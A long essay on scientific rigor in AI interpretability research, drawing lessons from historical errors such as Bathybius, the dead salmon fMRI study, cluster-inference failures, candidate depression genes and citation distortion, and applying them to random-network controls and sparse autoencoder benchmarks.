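In 1857 the British naval ship *Cyclops* surveyed the floor of the North Atlantic for a telegraph cable, and the mud it brought up went to the biologist Thomas Huxley. In *On Some Organisms Living at Great Depths in the North Atlantic Ocean* (1868), he reported that the old samples contained a transparent jelly studded with granules and tiny chalky plates. He took the jelly for protoplasm, the living substance of cells, and named it *Bathybius haeckelii* after Ernst Haeckel. Haeckel had recently described organisms made only of protoplasm and hoped they would help explain how life began, which Darwin's theory left open.

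Other observers agreed with Huxley. Haeckel examined mud from an 1869 cruise, and in *Life in the Deep Sea* (1870) Huxley expressed "great satisfaction" that Haeckel's conclusions matched his own in all the main points. That year Huxley told the Royal Geographical Society that Bathybius probably formed a continuous sheet around the Earth. George Wallich, a rival, thought Bathybius was a product of chemical decay, but he did not persuade the others.

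Pictures may have helped the idea spread. Dolan (2020) notes in *The famous and lesser-known illustrations of Thomas Huxley’s Bathybius* that Huxley published only three small, crude drawings, which looked like no known organism. Haeckel drew something more like an amoeba. The version most people saw came from a popular 1873 book by Charles Wyville Thomson, which showed Haeckel's figure against a black background that made it look solid. Each redrawing made Bathybius look more alive, without any new evidence that it was alive.

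HMS *Challenger* left England in December 1872 to explore the deep sea, with Wyville Thomson in charge of the science. John Murray, one of the naturalists on board, describes the search for Bathybius in the expedition's official narrative, *The Voyage of H.M.S. Challenger* (1885). For two and a half years the staff examined fresh mud under the microscope, sometimes for hours at a time, and saw no moving protoplasm. Then they noticed a jelly in bottles of mud preserved in plenty of alcohol, but not in mud kept in sea water or fresh water. When they stained the jelly, it looked just as Huxley and Haeckel had described Bathybius.

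They then mixed a small amount of pure sea water, without any mud, into a large amount of alcohol. This produced the same jelly, which the ship's chemist, John Young Buchanan, found to be calcium sulphate. The naturalists who gave instructions for the cable surveys had asked for the bottles to be filled with strong alcohol to preserve the mud, and the alcohol had created the supposed organism. The earlier work had lacked the control of testing pure sea water, which corresponds to testing an interpretability method on a network with random weights.

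Huxley could have run this control in 1868 with alcohol and a jar of sea water, but he would have had to do it carefully. Murray found that equal parts of alcohol and sea water gave only small crystals, while the jelly needed several times as much alcohol as water. A hasty control with too little alcohol would have wrongly suggested that Bathybius was not a product of the alcohol.

Murray considered the original conclusion "a very reasonable one", because the mud did contain organic matter and the jelly took up stains much as protoplasm does. *"Bathybius Haeckelii" and the psychology of scientific discovery* (1976) attributes the discovery to theory rather than observed data. The two judgements are compatible, because the staining was real evidence and a theory that required primitive slime made it easy to stop investigating.

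Wyville Thomson wrote to Huxley in June 1875, and Huxley published part of the letter that August in *Notes from the "Challenger"*. He took responsibility for the mistake, "if it be one", and gave the chemical explanation even more weight than Thomson did. The error had lasted seven years. Haeckel believed in Bathybius for longer. Dolan found it in editions of one of Haeckel's books up to 1879, but not in the 1889 edition.

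The science writer Richard Corfield thinks that Bathybius could have harmed biology as much as Lysenkoism, the doctrine of inherited acquired characteristics that damaged Soviet biology under Stalin. This seems exaggerated. The direct harm was many hours lost at the microscope, on an expedition that would have collected mud anyway, and some embarrassment when opponents of evolution used the affair. Huxley told the British Association in 1879 (*Report to BAAS*) that the argument of the president's address would be just as true if Bathybius did not exist. He also said that he was still suspending judgement because he had never had the chance to look for it at sea.

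### Where the comparison breaks down

Naturalists could correct one another partly because they could examine the same things. They exchanged specimens, and the *Challenger* expedition sent its plants to Kew for specialists to study. Cork and chicken embryos stay much the same over the centuries, so a microscopist with a better lens could return to an old question.

Interpretability does even better in one respect, because its measurements are exact and its experiments perfectly reproducible, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that researchers can edit a network in ways that neuroscientists cannot edit a brain, such as deleting whole layers. But repeating an experiment exactly also repeats any systematic error. Haeckel's agreement with Huxley added little evidence, and the same may be true when two groups train the same kind of autoencoder on the same network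 and agree. A change in how the naturalists stored their mud eventually exposed the mistake. Murray needed a ship to get fresh mud, but interpretability researchers can make such changes to their methods at a desk, so they have less excuse for not making them.

Interpretability's objects of study are much less stable than biology's. AI companies now replace their leading models every few months, and a circuit in one model may not exist in the next. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if different networks do not learn similar features, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". They compared this to a world in which every species had cells made of entirely different parts. Real species have cells with similar parts largely because they inherit them from common ancestors, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* notes that ordinary artificial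 networks have no true inheritance.

Older open models remain available, so researchers can check claims about them years later. But if a correction takes seven years, as it did for Bathybius, it will come too late for anyone who relied on the claim while the model was in use. Mistakes about methods last longer than mistakes about particular models, because researchers use the same methods on the next model.

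Interpretability tools also partly create what they show. The entries of a sparse autoencoder depend on its dictionary size and training as well as on the network. Experiments that alter activations carry a similar risk, since Saphra thinks the unfamiliar states they cause could sometimes produce patterns that look meaningful. Naturalists had this problem with alcohol too, but they could compare a preserved specimen with a fresh one, whereas interpretability researchers have no unaltered feature to compare with the autoencoder's version.

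### The cases people remember

Appeals to history also suffer from survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a practice only by the cases that turned out well. Olah and colleagues list moments when science "zoomed in", such as the discoveries of cells, DNA, atoms and subatomic particles, and all of them were successes. Even the false claim they discuss belonged to a theory that succeeded.

Suppose that 90% of successful sciences began with loose description. If 90% of failed research programmes did too, a loose beginning is no evidence of whether a field will succeed. To learn anything from the successes, we would also need to know how the failures began, and few people write histories of failures.

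The remembered failures are also unusual. Dolan suspects that without Haeckel's sample and pictures, Bathybius would have been forgotten, as Haeckel's other structureless organisms were. We know what harm it did because it was famous and an expedition happened to be able to test it. An obscure mistake could have wasted as much time without leaving any trace, so we can't infer from these three cases how often naturalists skipped a check without harm.

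### What the naturalists were sloppy about

Loose concepts were the most common of the five kinds of sloppiness among the naturalists. Hooke used "cell" to mean an empty space in cork, and Schwann later used it to mean a living unit. Hooke also generalised from few examples, as he did in his guess about the mould. Neither habit did much lasting harm in these cases, because later observers could look for themselves.

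Overclaiming was more serious. Schwann claimed that cells crystallised, though he had never seen it happen, and Huxley concluded from jars of mud that a layer of living jelly encircled the planet. The lack of a control did the most damage, because without one each new jar of preserved mud seemed to confirm the earlier ones.

There is little sign here of the fifth kind, unreported failure. Murray fully described the two and a half years in which he and his colleagues found nothing, and Huxley published the case against his own discovery about two months after Thomson wrote to him from Japan.

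## What the history of neuroscience shows

Neuroscientists are closer to the position of interpretability researchers than naturalists were, because naturalists could see the organisms they described, while neuroscientists have to infer what brain tissue computes from stains, electrodes and scanners. Lee Sharkey argues that interpretability inherited its paradigm from neuroscience. The history of neuroscience offers some support to both sides of the dispute over sloppiness. One famous discovery came from a stain that nobody understood, and another came from an accident with a glass slide. But brain-imaging researchers published thousands of papers without using a correction that their software already offered.

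### Golgi, Cajal and the same stain

In 1873 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi described a stain that turned a few nerve cells black and left the tissue around them clear. He hardened the tissue in potassium dichromate and soaked it in silver nitrate, and a dark silver salt filled some cells out to their fine branches. Nobody knew why it filled those cells and not their neighbours. This selectivity made the stain useful, because nerve cells are so densely packed that colouring all of them would have made them impossible to tell apart.

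Santiago Ramón y Cajal took up the method in Spain in 1887. He improved it by staining the tissue twice and by using embryos and young animals, whose nerve fibres mostly lack the fatty sheath that keeps the silver out. From 1888 he argued that nerve cells are separate units that touch without fusing. Golgi, using the same stain, believed that the cells' fibres joined in a continuous network. The two men shared the Nobel Prize in 1906, and Golgi attacked Cajal's theory in his prize lecture.

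Cajal was right that neurons are separate cells, and he would have lost decades if he had waited for somebody to explain the chemistry of the Golgi stain. His success is a good argument for using tools before anyone understands them. It doesn't justify sloppiness, because Cajal could not have supplied the missing explanation himself.

Researchers could not tell from the stain alone which theory was right, though. The gap between two nerve cells is usually about 20 nanometres wide, about a tenth of what a light microscope can resolve, so touching cells and fused cells could look the same on a slide. Another researcher who only repeated Golgi's or Cajal's staining would have added little. Other evidence supported Cajal's theory. Wilhelm His had concluded from embryos that each nerve fibre grows out of a single cell, and Auguste Forel had found that cutting a fibre caused only its own cell to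 waste away. Researchers finally saw the gap in the 1950s, using electron microscopes.

### Hubel and Wiesel's slide

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting spots straight into the eye with an ophthalmoscope. Hubel recalled in his 1981 Nobel lecture that one cell barely responded to the spots but fired like a machine gun when they inserted a glass slide into the instrument. The edge of the slide was casting a faint, straight shadow, and the cell responded when the shadow swept across the retina at a particular angle. Their 1959 paper describes the responses of individual cells with hardly any statistics.

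This case supports the argument for speed. Hubel and Wiesel had not set out to test lines, so an experiment that only compared their existing hypotheses would have missed the effect. The effect was also strong enough to hear over a loudspeaker, so a significance test would have added nothing.

Before publishing, they tested the accidental finding by turning the line to different angles. The cell's response weakened, and often disappeared, as the line moved away from the angle that produced the strongest response. Showing the same cell a line at the wrong angle served as a control. They left out unnecessary statistics, but they kept this comparison because the finding depended on it.

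### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

A cell may respond to lines at one angle without having the function of detecting lines. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much such evidence can reveal by applying neuroscience's standard analyses to a machine that people already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502 and written a simulation that tracks all 3,510 of its transistors.

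Engineers can describe this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. A successful analysis would have recovered something like that description. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, and the chip only started them up.

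They began with the equivalent of a lesion study, jamming each transistor in the "on" position in turn and checking whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. They found that 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, 200 for two of them and 186 for only one. Those 186 do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and the result would probably not carry over to other games. By the usual reasoning from lesions, some of them would still count as *Donkey Kong* transistors. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they delete a component and see one ability disappear.

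Next they looked for transistors that behaved like Hubel and Wiesel's cells. They counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors spiked much more often at a certain brightness. Jonas and Kording showed five of them, and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. This pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

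The remaining analyses also returned structure without much explanation:

| Analysis | What it returned | Why it did not explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types", including one that stores values | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in neurons | Very simple interactions produced the pattern, so it gave little clue to function |
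| Average activity in each region | Rhythms resembling those of a brain | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which asks whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some true links, such as from the registers to the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in *Pitfall*, and linked two independent parts of the decoder in *Donkey Kong* |
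| Reducing the activity of all transistors to six components | Components that followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Finding these signals does not reveal how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording set the number of components to six by hand because six gave the most interpretable results. They could check the components against 25 signals whose purpose they knew, which nobody can do with a brain.

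None of these failures was due to noise or a small sample, because the data were complete and the chip does the same thing every time. More careful measurement would not have rescued the analyses, which helps the case for speed. Jonas and Kording thought a better theory would have been the most obvious help, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. But they also recommended trying methods on systems with known workings before trusting them on the brain. This early check shows whether a method finds the things that are there, so it complements a test on a random network, which shows whether the method finds things that aren't.

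Jonas and Kording accept the objection that brains differ from processors. Brains are noisy, evolved and massively parallel, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. They advise caution about generalising, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study, because it is small, predictable and open to any experiment. They also concede that studying single units' responses may be more justified in brains, which might be more strongly divided into specialised areas, though they suspect that this division is partly an illusion.

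The choice of behaviour is a more serious weakness. Starting a video game uses many parts of the chip, whereas a good experimenter would try to isolate one function. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, and they call their test a check on the "naïve use" of these methods. Neuroscientists also follow one experiment with another, and someone who suspected a *Donkey Kong* transistor could have tested the idea on a fourth game. The study is therefore strong evidence against treating the result of a single analysis as an explanation, but much weaker evidence that a sustained programme of such analyses would fail. Interpretability researchers are well placed to run such a programme, since they can choose a network's inputs as freely as they can edit its parts.

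### The dead salmon

The chip produced misleading structure because it was doing something complicated. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) got a result from a dead salmon's brain, which had no neural activity, in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into thousands of small blocks called voxels, and researchers usually test each one separately.

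The team put a dead salmon in the scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, alternating with periods of rest. They asked the salmon which emotion each person was feeling. They compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. They called a voxel active if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tests. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels met this threshold, including a cluster in the brain cavity.

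A threshold of one in a thousand is strict for one test and very loose for 8,064. With m independent tests at threshold α, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

which here is more than 99.9%, and the expected number of false positives is about eight. Neighbouring voxels are not independent, so the real calculation is more complicated. The dependence also makes false positives clump together, so that they look more like a genuine active region.

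The team then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections. One limits the familywise error rate, which is the chance of getting any false positives, and the other limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported as active. Neither correction left any active voxels, even when the team relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

Skipping this correction was sloppy by any definition, because every major analysis package included one. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted how many fMRI studies published in 2008 had used it. The share was 74% in the journal *NeuroImage* and between 60% and 75% in four others, but only 9 of 42 researchers had used it at one conference poster session. They also knew of a worse habit, in which researchers corrected some comparisons and not others, depending on the results. (Their own write-ups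 are not spotless: the poster mentions 15 photographs and the article 48.)

Most published studies were therefore already correcting their statistics. Bennett, quoted in Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, wanted to reach "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics". The joke seems to have worked. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, which honours research that makes people laugh and then think, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credited it with changing how researchers think about corrections.

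### When the correction itself was wrong

Researchers who did correct their results could still get too many false positives. In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson published *Cluster failure*, a test of the three most common fMRI software packages. They took scans of 499 healthy people who had been given no task, invented the timings of an imaginary one, and ran about three million group analyses. Any response to the imaginary task had to be a false positive. The packages should have reported false positives in 5% of analyses, but in the worst cases the rate reached 70%.

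The problem came from a method called cluster inference. The researcher first keeps all voxels that pass a lenient threshold, then tests whether any group of adjacent remaining voxels is larger than chance would produce. The test requires an estimate of how large clusters in pure noise tend to be. The software's formulas assumed that the similarity between voxels falls off quickly with distance, following a bell curve, and that the signal is equally smooth all over the brain. Real scans violate both assumptions, so noise produces bigger clusters than the formulas predict. With a first threshold of 0.01, half of the analyses or more produced false positives. With a threshold of 0.001, the rate was much lower but usually still above 5%.

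This was a systematic error inside a check, and researchers who corrected their statistics had no reason to suspect it. Somebody found it by running the check on data that contained no effect. A different method, which shuffles the real data thousands of times to see how large chance clusters get, makes neither assumption and performed well in most of the tests.

*Cluster failure* then needed a correction itself. It had called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the entire literature, and the press repeated the number. In NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols regretted the figure and estimated a replacement. About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those used cluster inference, and 24% of those used a first threshold of 0.01 or looser, which leaves about 3,500 papers. The journal at first declined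 to print a correction because it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed.

The same calculation suggested that around 13,000 papers had used no correction. This omission, which the salmon study exposed, was thus several times as common as the software fault. Nichols did not think either group of papers should be thrown out, since strong effects would survive a better analysis. But readers can seldom tell which effects would, because few researchers had shared their data or full results.

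Some developers of the software thought the alarm was overdone. Cox and colleagues, in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" for concentrating on the highest error rates. Flandin and Friston replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the method fails only with a low first threshold, and that this was well known. If so, the knowledge had not reached everyone, since Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols estimated in *Cluster failure revisited* (2018) that about 2,500 of 23,000 fMRI papers had used the most problematic setting. To answer critics who considered their imaginary tasks unrealistic, they also tried new designs with two tasks and longer rests, in one case with different timings for every person, and the false-positive rates were no lower.

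### Dead salmons in interpretability

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies these lessons to neural networks. It defines a dead salmon as a case where researchers run a complete analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. Sparse autoencoders that find "features" in random networks are one example. The definition leaves out many other illusions, such as a plausible but mistaken account of a trained network.

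The paper's simplest example uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Correcting for multiple tests should remove them, as with the salmon.

A harder case involves probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT distinguished positive reviews from negative ones much better than chance, and the effect was too large for any correction for multiple tests to remove. But probes on randomly initialised copies also did well, because a review's words reveal much of its sentiment and a random network preserves some of that information.

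The proposed test compares the trained network with B random ones. If k of them score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

so a network that beats all of 20 random copies gets p = 1/21, or just under 0.05. With 100 random copies, no layer of BERT passed for film reviews. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. The test did not reject everything, however. In another model, probes for the latitude and longitude of places did clearly better on the trained network's final layers than on randomised ones, which supports the claim that the model learns something about geography.

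*The Dead Salmons* treats this control as a low bar. Its larger proposal is to regard every explanation as a statistical claim, an estimate that might be wrong. The researcher should specify which questions about the network the explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The best explanation e is then the one that minimises

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

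where D measures the disagreement. The researcher should report how much error remains, how uncertain the estimate is, and how it compares with suitable random or altered networks.

Even then, several incompatible explanations may achieve the same lowest error. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this the deeper difficulty. For example, in a tiny network, the input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Someone looking for the circuit can delete B and find that A alone always gives the right output, while someone else can delete A and find the same for B. Testing more inputs won't settle the disagreement, and neither will preferring the simpler circuit, because the two are equally simple.

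A different experiment will distinguish the circuits. If X is 0 and the researcher forces A to be 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B would output 0. Forcing B to be 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way, so only the full circuit remains. Similarly, Golgi's and Cajal's theories both fitted the same slides until other kinds of observation distinguished them.

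In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) asked whether interpretability's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation. Exhaustive searches of small networks found many incompatible explanations, and many remained after the researchers kept only the circuits that were both accurate and as small as possible.

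*The Dead Salmons* argues that many of the field's improvements in method so far, such as random baselines and limits on how powerful a probe may be, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its response to the objection that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics. The problem also affects people who care only about practical usefulness, because a benchmark score without a comparison can be spurious too.

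Testing a claim without a random-network control is usually sloppy, because these controls are available now and some take no more compute than running the model once. In most cases, no one can yet prove that an explanation of a large network is unique. Lacking that proof is not sloppy, but presenting one circuit as *the* mechanism without it is overclaiming. The proposal also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Hubel and Wiesel needed no statistics to notice that a cell had fired at the edge of a slide, and the exemption would have covered them until they claimed to know what the cell was responding to.

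## How uncaught errors compound

A false result does little harm if nobody uses it. Bathybius mainly wasted some of the *Challenger* naturalists' hours at the microscope, but the fault in cluster inference reached thousands of brain-imaging papers because it was in software that researchers shared. People who want early checks worry most about errors like this, which become part of other people's work.

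After a group publishes a false result, other researchers use it as a premise, usually without testing it, because they are trying to answer a different question. Then somebody builds it into a tool or a metric, and people who have never read the original paper come to depend on it. By this point many papers would lose their value if the result turned out to be false, so the researchers best able to test it have a reason not to. If the result fails a test anyway, they can often think of another explanation for the failure. Each step adds to the work that others spend on the result before somebody exposes it.

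An unreliable metric can spread errors even when the people using it are careful. Designers of sparse autoencoders mostly compare small changes, and later designers build on whichever version scored best. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that this produces real progress if the scores are reliable, but otherwise directs effort towards changes that only look better. Chanin checked six of the measures in *SAEBench*, the standard set of tests. Two of them switch off the autoencoder entries most closely tied to a concept and measure the effect. With 500 entries switched off, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

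Chanin also trained four similar designs three times each, using a different random seed each time. On several measures, each of the three rounds produced a different winner. Someone who ran the comparison once would have reported a winner chosen largely by chance, and the next group might have built on that result.

### How many positive results are true

The damage depends partly on how many published results are false to begin with. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made a simple formula for this famous. It uses the prior, which is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the power, which is the chance that a study detects a true effect, and the false-positive rate, which is the chance that a study "detects" an effect that isn't there:

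share of positive results that are true = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

In *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020) assume that 9% of tested hypotheses are true, based on estimates for psychology, and that studies detect a true effect 80% of the time. Out of 100 hypotheses, 9 are true, and studies detect 7.2 of them on average. With the conventional false-positive rate of 5%, the 91 false hypotheses add an average of 4.55 positive results. They also try a rate of 20%, to represent researchers who adjust their analyses until they get a positive result.

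| | False-positive rate 0.05 | False-positive rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives per 100 studies | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| False positives per 100 studies | 4.55 | 18.2 |
| Share of positives that are true | 61% | 28% |
| Chance that three independent positives are all true | 23% | 2% |

The last row shows how errors compound. Each result in the first column is more likely true than false, but an argument that needs three of them probably has a false premise, because the chance that all three are true is only about 0.23 (0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61).

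Ioannidis added a term for bias, u, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive because of flawed design, flawed analysis or selective reporting. If u is 10%, the 61% falls to 36%. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect. But they found the proof partly circular, because in the model no study, however good, can provide more than modest evidence.

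In reply, Ioannidis (2007) pointed to a useful property of the model. As studies get larger and chance errors shrink towards zero, the share of positive results that are true approaches

R / (R + u)

where R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested. With 9 true hypotheses for every 91 false ones and u at 10%, the limit is just under 50%. Perfect statistics would therefore still leave half the positive results false. Nobody knows the prior or the bias in interpretability, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate the field's error rate.

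### Building on a result as a test of it

The 23% figure holds only if nobody learns anything about the three results while using them. But a researcher who builds on a false claim may find that the new project doesn't work. For example, if a paper wrongly claims that a certain direction in a model's activations represents deception, a lie detector based on that direction should perform badly. Checking every claim before publication could be a waste of time, since later work will test the important ones anyway.

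Repeating a study is a powerful check against random error. If an independent study with the same power and false-positive rate confirms a result that had a 61% chance of being true, the chance rises to 96%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) made this point in a reply to Ioannidis subtitled *But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*.

A failed project doesn't show which premise was wrong. Suppose a lie detector depends on three results, each with a 61% chance of being true, and its builder learns that at least one is false. Each result then has about a 50% chance of being false. In practice, the builder wouldn't even know that one of them is false, because the detector may have failed through a programming mistake. Most people would probably suspect their own work before a published paper, and if they abandon the project without reporting the failure, the next group starts from the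 same false premise.

Systematic error is worse because a later project that builds on it may appear to succeed. For example, a group that trusts automatic ratings can design a new autoencoder, get even higher ratings and publish without noticing that random networks score well too. The ratings have other flaws that affect everyone who uses them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that, on partly reconstructed test data, a rule that ignored the descriptions outscored the language models rating them.

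With a false-positive rate of 0.2, the formula gives a rise in the share of true results from 28% to 61% after an independent confirmation. If the flaw that produced a false positive is certain to produce it again, the share falls to 24%, because some true results fail to replicate while all the false ones replicate. Building on a claim is therefore a good test only if the new work could fail when the claim is false, which usually means using a different method or trying to make something that works by measures other than the laboratory's own.

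### Genes for depression

Researchers looking for depression genes kept searching despite repeated failures. From the early 1990s, they chose likely "candidate" genes in advance and compared people with different versions of them. The favourite was SLC6A4, which is involved in transporting serotonin, a chemical messenger long suspected of a role in depression. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013, a search for articles on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 hits. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, and few groups agreed with one another.

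Attempts to repeat the early findings gave inconsistent results. In the early 2000s Caspi and colleagues proposed an explanation: the short version of SLC6A4 raises the risk of depression mainly in people who have been through stressful events. Other researchers had cited that paper more than 8,000 times by 2018. Another possible explanation was that researchers were studying the right genes but the wrong variants. Both ideas were reasonable, and both gave researchers a reason to respond to failed replications with more studies of the same genes.

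In 2019 Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression with data from about 620,000 people. As a set, they were no more closely associated with depression than randomly chosen genes, according to CU Boulder's *Do ‘depression genes’ exist?* (2019). Allowing for trauma or poverty made no difference. Childhood trauma strongly predicted depression in the same data, so the measurements were good enough to detect a real effect.

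The earlier samples had been far too small. Border and colleagues cite a review of studies from 2000 to 2009 that looked for genes whose effect depends on a person's circumstances. Half of those studies had 345 participants or fewer, but a study would need about 34,000 for an 80% chance of detecting the strongest single variant known by 2018. In the same review, 96% of new claims were positive, but only 27% of replication attempts were. The problem extended beyond depression. Moonesinghe and colleagues mention a survey in which only 6 of 166 links between genes and common diseases replicated consistently.

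The first of these studies were not necessarily sloppy. Border and colleagues call the candidates "defensible targets" for their time, when scanning the whole genome was still too expensive. The later studies are harder to defend. Keller said that geneticists had known for years that the approach was flawed, while researchers in psychology and other fields kept publishing studies that used it. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, still treats candidate-gene findings as worth interpreting, though it acknowledges that a large, reliable effect from any single common variant is unlikely. Specialists can correct an error long before researchers in other fields stop relying on it.

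### A belief that grew by citation

Researchers can also overlook contrary evidence because the papers they read never mention it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced how this happened with a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations connecting them.

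Four papers with original data, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six contained data that weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this original data, even though nobody had refuted the other six. Even the laboratory that supported the claim almost never cited two of its own papers whose data counted against the claim.

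Other researchers then built on the claim. Seventeen papers presented animals or cell cultures as models of the disease, and 31 of their 32 citations to original data went to the four supportive papers. Reviews added support without adding data. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains in which each paper cites the next. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553, and 63% of all paths ran through a single review. Only 28 paths carried the critical view. Some papers also presented a cited paper's hypothesis as fact.

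The habit also affected funding. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant proposals that discussed the claim and found biased citation or invented support in eight.

Greenberg did not test whether the claim is true, and because the study covered only one claim, it can't show how common such cases are. They also occur outside medicine. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applied a similar analysis to nearly 3,000 documents about irrigation and water, looking for citation chains that end in a paper that either doesn't make the claim or makes it without a source.

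### Why more studies may not help

The critical papers on myositis were at least published. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models what happens when most negative results go unpublished. In the model, researchers test one claim repeatedly until readers are nearly certain that it is true or false. All positive results are published, but only some negative ones. Readers apply Bayes' rule to the published results without allowing for the unpublished ones.

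Suppose the claim is false, the false-positive rate is 0.05 and the power is 0.8. A positive result is 16 times as likely if the claim is true (0.8/0.05), so each one multiplies a reader's odds by 16. A negative result is 4.75 times as likely if the claim is false (0.95/0.2), so each one divides the odds by 4.75. A hundred studies will produce about 5 positive results and 95 negative ones. Readers who see all of them will reject the claim. If only one negative result in twenty appears, readers see about five of each kind, and their odds change by a factor of

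(16 / 4.75)⁵ ≈ 430

in favour of a false claim. Every study in this example was honest and competent.

With these error rates, readers drift towards the false claim if researchers publish fewer than about one in eleven negative results. Publication rates in real fields can come close to that. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials in which researchers published 37 of 38 positive trials. They published only 3 of 24 negative trials as negative, and presented another five as positive. Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't solve the problem, because below that rate the average new publication moves readers further towards the false claim.

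Some of the model's results support people who favour speed. True claims are almost always accepted, so nearly all the danger lies in accepting false ones. Far fewer false claims survive if negative results become easier to publish once a claim is popular, which may happen because refuting a widely held belief is interesting. Nissen and colleagues also expect a false "fact" to contradict other facts eventually, which forces the field to re-examine it. But they say that, in their experience, corrections seldom appear in journals as prestigious as the one that published the original. Lewandowsky and Oberauer add that publishing a failed replication does not seem to reduce how often people cite the original finding.

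Nobody has measured what fraction of interpretability's negative results is published. It may well be low, since Lan and colleagues observed that researchers share many failures only in chat servers and private messages.

### The missing scoreboard

Mainstream machine learning seems to be an exception. Its researchers often work fast, with weak statistics and little theory, yet their systems keep improving. Zach Furman, a researcher who has urged more caution in interpretability, attributes this to the field's public benchmarks. Researchers can test a new idea for training image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. If the idea is bad, accuracy doesn't rise and people drop it, whatever the paper claims. Such tests catch most mistakes before anyone builds on them.

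Interpretability has no such number to measure whether someone has understood a network. Furman thinks that many of its researchers learned their habits in mainstream machine learning and kept them after losing the protection that made those habits safe. As evidence, Furman cites the microprocessor study and several methods that caused great excitement and then stalled, including saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, but concedes that this verdict is perhaps a bit harsh. Furman says researchers should ask, before publishing, where they could be fooling themselves and which test would reveal it, but doesn't propose one standard for everybody.

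A commenter who had worked on *InterpBench* (2024) replied that networks with known internal algorithms could provide the missing way to score methods. *InterpBench* is a collection of 86 small networks trained to contain particular circuits, so researchers can compare a circuit-finding method's answer with the truth. In its tests, a method called ACDC found the true circuits substantially more often than two versions of an older method, but the tests could not distinguish ACDC from a third competitor.

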